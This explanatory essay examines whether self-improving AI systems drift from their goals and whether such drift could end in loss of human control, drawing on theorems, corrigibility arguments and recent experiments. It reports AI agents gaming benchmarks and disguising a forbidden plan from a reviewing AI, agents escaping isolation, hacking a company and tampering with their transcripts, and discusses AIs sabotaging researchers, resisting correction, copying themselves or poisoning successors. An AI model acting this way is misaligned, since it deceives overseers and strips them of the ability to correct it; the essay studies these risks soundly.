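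Restrictions also limit improvement. Zhang and colleagues developed hyperagents because the fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine was holding it back, and only people can improve the parts that an operator freezes. Over time there will be good reasons to update a protected test. If the staff then ask the agent to write the new version because nobody else has time, the restriction provides little protection.

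### Records and rollback

Gong and colleagues propose recording where each accepted change came from, the test results that supported it, who or what approved it, any change in permissions, and what now depends on it. This record can reveal that evidence is less independent than it looks. In one of their examples, a research agent reuses a false result to support several new hypotheses, which then seem to confirm one another. Similarly, if three judges approve a change but all learned from the same model's ratings, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one judge's opinion.

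Recording what a change influenced is easy for files but difficult once a system summarises its notes or trains on them, because a summary rarely lists its sources and many examples affect each weight. Gaps in the record matter most after something goes wrong, because an operator who doesn't know what a bad change influenced must either discard a lot of good work or risk leaving part of the fault in place.

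Wang and colleagues propose comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and restoring the last verified version if they have moved too far from the original. This limits drift between checks but also discards useful improvements. They suggest keeping the knowledge that someone has assessed as safe, but this again requires a trustworthy evaluator.

Restoring the agent alone may not be enough. If the admission rule became weaker on the twentieth night and the owners restore only the agent's tools from the nineteenth, the weakened rule will admit the same kinds of change again. They have to restore the updater and the evaluator as well. They also have to base the decision to roll back on a monitor that hasn't drifted, or nobody will see a reason to roll back.

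A rollback does not fix other models that may have trained on the faulty version's output, and it does not undo damage outside the computer. Gong and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid, where restoring an older control program does not by itself stop a cascade of failures that has already begun.

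## Would a self-improving system keep its goals or repair its own errors?

External tests, protected parts and saved versions all depend on the operator to keep the system from drifting. According to an older argument, a capable system would do much of this itself, because an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its designers counteract them, including drives to improve itself and to preserve its goals. Suppose the coding agent's goal is to repair software without deleting any file its owners want to keep. An edit that removed the part about files would let it finish more repairs. But if the agent predicts what the edited version would do and judges that by its current goal, it will reject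 the edit because the new version would delete files their owners want to keep. For the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. At each step $t$, their agent chooses something to do in the world and also chooses the policy $\pi_{t+1}$, the rule for selecting actions, that it will follow from the next step on. A utility function $u$ gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a point at the next step is worth 0.99 points now. After a history $h$, the agent values a choice $a_t$ at

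$$Q_t(h, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\bigr]$$

where $h'$ is the history after this step and $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the expected discounted score of everything that follows. The agent uses its present utility function, $u_t$, to score the whole future. It also takes into account that the new policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, will be making the decisions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with the best possible policy by this measure, every policy it later switches to does equally well by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster.

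Both features of the formula are necessary. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a program, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have then gets a perfect score by using the bug. An agent that overlooks how a new policy would affect its later behaviour is indifferent between modifications, and may damage itself by accident. An agent that follows the formula leaves its utility function alone, because a version satisfied with any move would win fewer games. However, the theorem doesn't rule out that agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

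The overnight coding agent doesn't follow this formula, because no part of it predicts how later versions will behave and judges them by its present goals. In self-distillation, the model doesn't decide anything about the change. Even an agent that followed the formula would need to know what each modification does. The theorem assumes this knowledge, but the scripts and notes that made agents less careful in the earlier experiments had no obvious connection with anyone's goals. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a capable agent to refuse an open offer to rewrite its goals, but a much weaker reason to expect it to notice drift.

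### A preserved goal keeps its faults

Suppose the coding agent's owners gave it a goal that forbids deleting files but forgot to forbid overwriting them. If the agent preserves this goal perfectly, it will have zero drift after a thousand cycles but will still be overwriting files.

An agent that preserves its goals may also be harder to correct than one that drifts. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers want to correct a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist, because by its present utility function their change is as bad as an accidental one. Having the agent learn its goals from people over time may not avoid the problem. If learning changes the utility function, an agent that judges the future by its present one has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

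Goal preservation therefore helps only if the goals were right when the agent became able to protect them.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem also assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices are only nearly the best. They allow the agent to lose up to a small amount $\epsilon$ of its total discounted score, compared with the best possible choice at the start. With self-modification, the value it can lose from step $t$ onwards is then at most

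$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially with $t$. The second term is the maximum possible value, because an agent that scores 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof is short. If the agent's choices cause a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$, that loss is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the point of view of the first step. The agent's total error at the first step is at most $\epsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \leq \epsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the result. For example, let $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the maximum total is 100 points, and let the agent be careless about a tenth of a point:

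| Steps since the start | Largest possible loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 15 |
| 688 | 100 |

Measured from the start, losing everything after step 688 counts as a loss of a tenth of a point, so an agent that tolerates errors of this size may choose successors that lead to it. A less patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same error relative to the maximum, can reach that outcome in 66 steps.

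This result depends on imperfect choice combined with discounting. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is zero at every step, which is the result of Everitt and colleagues. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. These agents' losses don't grow over time, because an agent that always picks what it thinks is best never picks a successor it thinks is worse. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 points out of 100 from any step onwards. This limits the loss from preserving a slightly flawed goal. But a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by only 0.001, the bound is 18 points.

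These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no operator can correct it. The agent's loss by its own discounted measure stays at $\epsilon$, so the deterioration matters only to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake. But Tětek and colleagues expect designers to discount the future mainly because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute, in which case the designers would care about those steps.

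The exponential growth also depends on judging the agent only at the start. If each new version had to be within $\epsilon$ of the best choice by the original goals when it took over, the loss from then on could never exceed $\epsilon$. This is another reason to compare every version with a fixed reference.

### Proving that each change is an improvement

An agent could avoid small mistakes by accepting only changes it has proved to be improvements. Proof is attractive for a system that changes itself very often, because testing alone can't establish the very low error rates needed over a million changes.

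Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program designed to work this way. According to his overview of AI's history, *2006* (2007), the machine's original software contains axioms that describe its hardware, the software itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function of their choice. A part called the proof searcher systematically generates pairs made up of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

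$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{rewrite now}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{keep searching}\,]$$

where $U$ is the utility it expects to gain. "Keep searching" includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. This is why Schmidhuber can claim that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, and not merely better than the current program. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

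The guarantee depends on the axioms being right. If the utility function counts finished repairs and leaves out permissions, the machine may correctly prove that it should bypass a permission check. If the axioms describe a disposable test machine but the program is running on a payment server, the proof is valid but doesn't apply to the server. The machine also has to skip any useful change for which it can't find a proof. That probably rules out most useful changes, since few people can write axioms that describe a company's customers or the internet.

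### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proofs creates a further difficulty when an agent tries to build a successor that relies on them in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building very similar agents, which in turn approve building more similar agents, like tiles repeating across a floor.

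Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that is faster and knows more but uses the same system and the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because the point of building a more capable successor is that it will think of things the agent hasn't. The agent therefore has to reason from the rule:

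1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It must prove the second line within $T$, and in general it can't, even though the line looks harmless because the agent relies on $T$ for everything it does.

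Let $\varphi$ be any statement, such as "deleting this file is safe", and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The second line then has the form $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

$T$ can prove that any proof it gives of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. If $T$ could prove that all its proofs are correct, it would prove every statement, including $0 = 1$, and would be useless.

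Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's better-known result that no consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Let $T'$ be $T$ with the added assumption that $\varphi$ is false. Since $T'$ proves that $\varphi$ is false, it also proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. $T'$ can also prove that if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ doesn't cause a contradiction. So $T'$ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. This means that assuming $\varphi$ is false contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

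The agent could get around the obstacle by adding "whatever $T$ proves is true" as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system can prove that $T$ is sound, but not that it is sound itself, so the agent can approve only a successor that reasons in the weaker system. An agent that starts with fifty such axioms, stacked one on another, can approve a chain of at most fifty successors, each with one axiom fewer than the last. The same problem arises if the agent leaves itself unchanged and only wants to prove that its decisions tomorrow will be safe.

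The successor may still be safe, because the agent can be right about everything and yet be unable to prove it. Today's coding agents avoid this obstacle by accepting changes based on tests, but tests don't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

Later work has made some progress by replacing proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that an agent reasoning this way would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind for agents that use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

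One version of their agent plans its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If its success depends only on what it does, not on how its code works, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can plan the same behaviour without a modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision, and no real agent could carry out the calculation.

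The other version makes one decision at a time, which can leave it worse off. Suppose it has to press a green or red button, then choose again after someone erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. It would earn more as an agent that always pressed green, so it has a reason to modify itself. To prove that this version won't modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces such traps, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try to replace this assumption with more realistic ones. They describe all their results as preliminary sketches and think such theorems are far from giving practical advice.

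### Would an AI be afraid of its successor?

If an agent can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, it might decide not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that improved AI systems threaten the AI that creates them for the same reasons they threaten people. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and assumes only that the system acts as if it had reasons and goals.

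Suppose an AI that makes paper clips wants to train a better one. If it rewards its successor only for the successor's own paper clips, it creates a rival for the world's steel. It could instead give both systems the same objective, so that each gets credit for all paper clips. But what a system learns to pursue may differ from the objective its training rewards. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while the successor comes to value casting them because it discovers that casting is faster. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a game that always had more chests than keys. When it later had twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless.

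According to Salib, recognising that a more capable AI might have conflicting goals is easier than building one, and building one is easier than making it reliably share its builder's goals. He expects an AI to acquire these abilities in order of difficulty, so it would see the risk before it could improve itself, and would then decline to do so until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

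He raises several objections himself. An AI might run exact copies of itself, although copies whose goals refer to themselves could become rivals too. Or it might only move to faster hardware. That is less risky but could require a new chip factory, which people would probably notice. Competition might also force AI systems to improve even if each would prefer not to. He thinks they could coordinate better than people can, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. But people would still be building new systems.

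Salib's argument doesn't describe current development very well. Language models could already explain the risk in 2024, and agents now do much of the engineering that goes into their successors, with no sign of holding back because of it. Salib could reply that his argument applies only to systems that pursue their own goals, and that people may develop unaware, tool-like systems and use them to improve AI, which he considers a serious danger. But then the argument is of little use to an operator who is using such tools now.

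A second problem is that the operator may train a successor whether or not the current system helps. This gives the current system a reason to take part, because helping is its only way to influence the successor's goals. The argument is also weaker for small changes than for a large, visible step. An agent that would refuse to build a strange new system might still accept sixty small changes to itself, since none of them looks like a new system.

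Salib suggests that AI systems acting on this fear could hold back human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results, and that this might save people from building something worse. Even so, operators might not welcome it, because they have already lost some control over an AI that secretly sabotages their work.

### Systems that want to be corrected

In 2017, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving AI systems a disposition, usually called corrigibility, that would make them help remove their own faults. According to Demski and colleagues, when a person tries to modify a corrigible system, the system doesn't want to interfere by preventing or encouraging the change or by manipulating the person.

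Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. Suppose a coding agent wants its owners to stay in control but has picked up a habit of leaving failed tests out of its reports. When it notices the habit, it tells its owners or helps to remove it, because it knows they would want that. An agent that only preserved its goals might protect the habit. Christiano compared corrigibility to a broad basin of attraction, a region in which everything moves towards the same point. Developers wouldn't have to get the disposition exactly right, as long as the system started inside the basin.

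How wide the basin is depends on how fast new faults appear and how much their repair relies on the system's cooperation. Let $e_t$ be the share of situations in which the system evades correction at cycle $t$. Suppose each cycle adds $d$ to that share, while repair removes some of it, at a rate proportional to how often the system still cooperates:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + d - 0.125\,e_t\,(1 - e_t)$$

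With $d = 0.02$, repair balances new faults at $e = 0.2$ and at $e = 0.8$. A system that starts anywhere below 0.8 moves towards 0.2, so the basin is wide, although the system never becomes perfect. A system that starts above 0.8 gets steadily worse, because it cooperates too rarely for repair to keep up. With $d = 0.03$, the system settles at 0.4 and the edge of the basin is at 0.6. If $d$ is more than 0.03125, there is no basin, and even a perfectly corrigible system gets worse until it evades every correction. An operator who doubles the amount of change per cycle could therefore eliminate a wide basin, even if the system starts out just as willing to accept correction.

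These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the width of the basin in a real system. The basin may also not have the shape Christiano described. A system can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, and much drift consists of changes too small for anyone to notice. A single update can also change a system greatly, as in emergent misalignment, and may move it out of the basin before any repair begins.

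The system may also be wrong about what needs correcting. Suppose its owners meant to train it to want to stay under their control, but it learned to want their approval instead. It will readily fix faults that annoy them, but it has a reason to hide faults they would rather not hear about. Over time, its corrections may bring it closer to the goal it learned instead of the one its owners intended.

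Yudkowsky has objected that corrigibility conflicts with the pursuit of almost any goal, since an agent that lets people change its goal is less likely to achieve the original one. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues supports this objection for agents that maximise a fixed utility function. Christiano had in mind an agent that instead cares about what its operator wants at the time, but nobody has proved that such an agent would keep caring about this through repeated self-modification. Tětek and colleagues consider robust corrigibility in strong AI systems far from solved.

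The experiments on progressive misalignment didn't test Christiano's claim about the basin, because the models in them had no opportunity to examine or repair themselves.

### Claude as a repairer of other models

There is now evidence that AI systems can repair known faults in other models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals) with little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, one at a time: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing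 uncertainty. The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared the results. They could not train the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

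$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and methods were scored on how much of the gap to 100% they closed on each one. For example, a method that raises a model's honesty score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

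Chen and colleagues tested whether the repairs went beyond the benchmarks, using one that the agents never saw and conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and it also did so in nearly all of the conversations. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the repair did not generalise, so an operator who wants an automated repair to last should measure the fault in several ways.

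Most of the methods trained a model on its own outputs. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% used a form of self-distillation, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Self-distillation had made models less safe in the progressive misalignment experiments, but it made them safer here, where agents selected the answers to correct a particular fault and tested the result.

The comparison with people is less informative. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours to write up an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The automated researchers' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results.

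A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on scoring well might manipulate the tests.

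All ten of the reported repair methods also made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The checks were too coarse to catch these losses, because a method failed only if the loss was more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues compared each repaired model with the original, so the losses could not build up. If an operator made one such repair per cycle and compared each version only with the previous one, the model could lose some 50 points in five cycles without failing a check.

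In the experiment closest to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet could only create training data, and it had to address all ten faults together without making any of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set of about 2,400 examples raised the model's safety score to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

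This is encouraging for an operator who knows which fault to look for. It is weaker evidence that a self-improving system would stay safe by itself, because people chose the ten faults, the measures and the rules for rejecting a method. The agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for, and some faults may appear only during tasks that take days, which would make each repair attempt slow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a self-improving system would keep undergoing. They also did not have a repaired model repair its own successor, so the study can't show whether a fault in the repairer would carry over to the next version. In the main experiments, Claude models proposed the repairs, and another Claude model conducted and judged the test conversations. If the models tended to miss the same kind of fault,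 that fault could have gone undetected in all of those conversations.

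## From drift to loss of control: the argument and its premises

Claude agents repaired faults that people had already named and could measure. The argument that drift ends in loss of control is mostly about faults that nobody has named. It has four premises:

1. Unintended changes accumulate as a system goes through many cycles of self-modification.
2. The operator does not notice them in time.
3. The operator's power to correct the system shrinks as the cycles proceed.
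4. The changed system does serious harm.

Anthropic came close to this argument in June 2026, when it described three possible futures. In one, progress stalls. In another, which the company thinks is most likely, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the direction and judge the results. In the last, AI systems build their own successors, and the rare misalignment in today's models might become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. Anthropic doesn't predict this outcome, and thinks models in that future might instead discover better alignment methods than people have, or be wise enough to stop if they can't. But it warns that people may lack the tools to tell which of these is happening.

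Paul Christiano, who proposed the basin of corrigibility, has given a stronger warning. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His opinion carries some weight because he had been fairly hopeful about self-correction, but it doesn't show which premises are true.

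All four premises have to hold for the same system. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be $0.5^4$, or about 6%. Someone can therefore find every premise plausible and still expect things to go well, although 6% would be a very high risk of something irreversible.

### Do the changes accumulate?

The experiments described earlier are the best evidence for this premise. Training on their own answers made models less safe, and saving lessons from harmless tasks made agents less careful. No single step looked alarming in either case.

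But most of those systems were small, and the loops had little or nothing in them to restore what was lost. A company's development process is different. It often trains a new model from scratch, so the old weights don't carry over, and it puts each release through safety training. Suppose that five points of some safety property disappear between releases, and that safety training then removes 90% of the accumulated loss. Just before safety training, the loss can never exceed

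$$5 + 0.5 + 0.05 + \dots \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

which is little more than one release's worth, however many releases there are.

That limit applies only to properties the safety training targets. If nobody trains the model to report its failed tests, for example, nothing restores that habit, and a drop of five points per release becomes 50 points after ten. Even a model trained from scratch can inherit changes from earlier models, since they may have written its training data, its code and the tests it has to pass. Unintended changes probably accumulate in loops where nothing corrects them. Whether they accumulate across a leading company's releases is an open question, which the company could answer by testing its old models.

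### Will the operator notice in time?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that people lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find problems when they take less part in AI research. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, for the claim that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. It also cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra to support its claim that recent models have become harder to oversee.

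The loss of expertise may have begun. In June, Anthropic quoted an employee who had not written any code for about five months. That person may still read code very well, but that skill is hard to keep for years without practice.

The usual reply is that people still set the goals and judge the results. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, and people could see that this was better without following each experiment.

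However, the agents' method, which scored 97% on the researchers' own measure, did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. The experiment therefore supports both sides. Judging results can work, but people found this method's limit only because someone tried it outside the original test. If a system drifts in a property that no test covers, nobody has a reason to make that extra check.

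Noticing a problem also takes time because there are many incidents to examine. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If there were 20,000 incidents and each took an hour to examine, ten people would need about a year. Software can sort the incidents first, but the operator then depends on the software to sort them correctly.

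### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

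Nobody has publicly tied this attack to accumulated self-modification, though it looks like an example of drift ending in loss of control. Chan and colleagues use it to illustrate escape from containment, which they list separately from a misaligned system's "poisoning" of its successors. One round of training could have made the agents willing to exceed their instructions, or the model might always have behaved this way when it had the chance. To show drift, OpenAI would have to run saved earlier versions through the same tests and find that this willingness had grown over many updates without anyone intending it.

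The incident is better evidence about whether operators would notice a problem. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they broke into another company before anyone stopped them. They also tried to alter the transcripts an operator would need to find out what had happened. Drift would probably take longer to notice than a break-in, because it may have no outside victim to report it. An agent that modified itself every night would complete nine more cycles if its operator took nine days to trace a problem to it.

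The attack did not lead to a permanent loss of control. Enough of the record survived for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved and worked together. More capable agents might have hidden more of what they did.

### How fast would the cycles come?

Drift can occur even if AI progress doesn't speed up. A system that loses half a point per cycle loses 20 points in 40 cycles, whether those take a month or ten years. But faster cycles allow more drift before the operator can respond. Suppose an operator needs four weeks to detect a problem, confirm it and agree on what to do. In that time, the system loses another two points at one cycle a week, or 14 at one cycle a day.

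Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if

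$$\rho \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

Here $\rho$ is the return to research, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate $\rho$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The condition therefore requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to be above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

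The actual gain was probably smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Early studies found no clear productivity gain from AI, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, which gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is likely to be lower still.

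A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. With these figures, each trip around the loop returns $6.5 \times 0.087 \approx 0.56$ of the push that began it. While outside inputs keep growing, these returns add up, and the total effect is about $1/(1-0.56) \approx 2.3$ times what the inputs would achieve alone. The effect fades if the inputs stop growing. An operator might therefore face about twice the pace of change without any intelligence explosion.

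The margin below the threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI research. If $\rho$ were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and 9% would exceed it. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They also expect each further point of capability to help research more than the last, so an average over the past two years may be too low for the next two.

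Calculations that assume full automation show faster progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed within their range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which software research was fully automated and other sectors were 5% automated, and growth became explosive within six years. Both calculations assume that AI can do all the research, so they don't contradict the finding that today's loop is too weak.

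Several things could slow the loop down. New ideas may get harder to find, experiments may need more computing power than companies have, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Each generation also takes time, and large training runs can currently take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero.

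Chan and colleagues point out that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model with shorter rounds of further training. Each cycle would be quicker, but models would be trained from scratch less often, and the earlier experiments found drift in this kind of repeated training.

The companies' own measurements don't establish how close they are. By November, Anthropic had not said that it had met its policy threshold of twice the earlier pace, but METR's estimate was about that high. For drift, it would be more useful to know how many changes the company accepts between thorough safety reviews, which can be counted without a theory of economic growth.

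### Can the operator go back?

Operators can save and restore earlier versions of a system, which seems to be a strong objection to the premise that their power shrinks. Leaving aside the limits of rollback described earlier, the first version's saved weights are as good after a thousand cycles as on the first day.

The longer drift goes unnoticed, the more a company loses by restoring an earlier version. Suppose a company discovers in week 40 that its coding agent has been weakening permission checks since week 2. Restoring the week 1 version means giving up 39 weeks of improvements, some of which customers now rely on. Managers still have the right to restore it, but if competitors are still moving ahead, they may decide to patch the current version instead and hope that the patch is enough.

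Anthropic describes the same pressure among companies. It says that a company pausing alone would mostly change which company leads, and that any company that secretly kept going during a joint pause could take the lead. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

An operator can limit the work lost in undoing a fault by testing a version thoroughly every month and saving it if it passes. Undoing a fault that appears in the thirty-eighth week then means losing only a few weeks of work. This helps much less if the monthly tests miss the fault, because the most recent version without it may be very old, and nobody can be sure which one it is.

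The shrinking of an operator's power can come about in several ways, and some of them don't require the system to resist anyone.

### When people can no longer follow the work

Anthropic compares its own situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a job takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the job takes 21 hours, and 95% of that time is review. Making the job much faster would then require shortening the review.

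A company could respond by reviewing only a sample of changes, then only summaries, and finally only the changes that an AI reviewer flags. Each step might be reasonable given the good results so far. By then, the staff could still stop the system or reject a change, but they would have no basis for deciding when to do so. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

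People often manage work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital director who can't operate on a heart can still judge a heart surgeon by relying on other surgeons, medical examinations and records of how patients fared, and much of this evidence comes from people who didn't train with the surgeon. An operator whose reviewer, tests and summaries all come from the same family of models lacks that independence. AI can also help people oversee work by explaining code or pointing out where two reviewers disagree, which may let them follow far more of it than they could alone. It is unclear whether such tools will improve as fast as the work grows.

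This seems the most likely way for control to weaken in the near future, because it takes only ordinary pressure to save time. It is also the easiest to reverse early on, since a company can hire reviewers and slow down. Reversing it would be much harder after several years without people who understand the system.

### When a drifted system protects its new goals

A system might also act to prevent its own correction. Under the earlier argument about goal preservation, it has a reason to do so if it plans ahead and judges the future by its present goals. It could hide its behaviour, copy itself elsewhere, or train its successors to share its goals, which Chan and colleagues call poisoning.

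A system that is good at preserving its goals shouldn't drift, so drift and goal preservation can occur in the same system only in a certain order. The goals have to change while the system is too weak to protect them, or too little concerned with its own future to try. The system then has to become capable enough to preserve whatever goals it has by that time. Small early changes could therefore matter a great deal, even if drift later stops completely.

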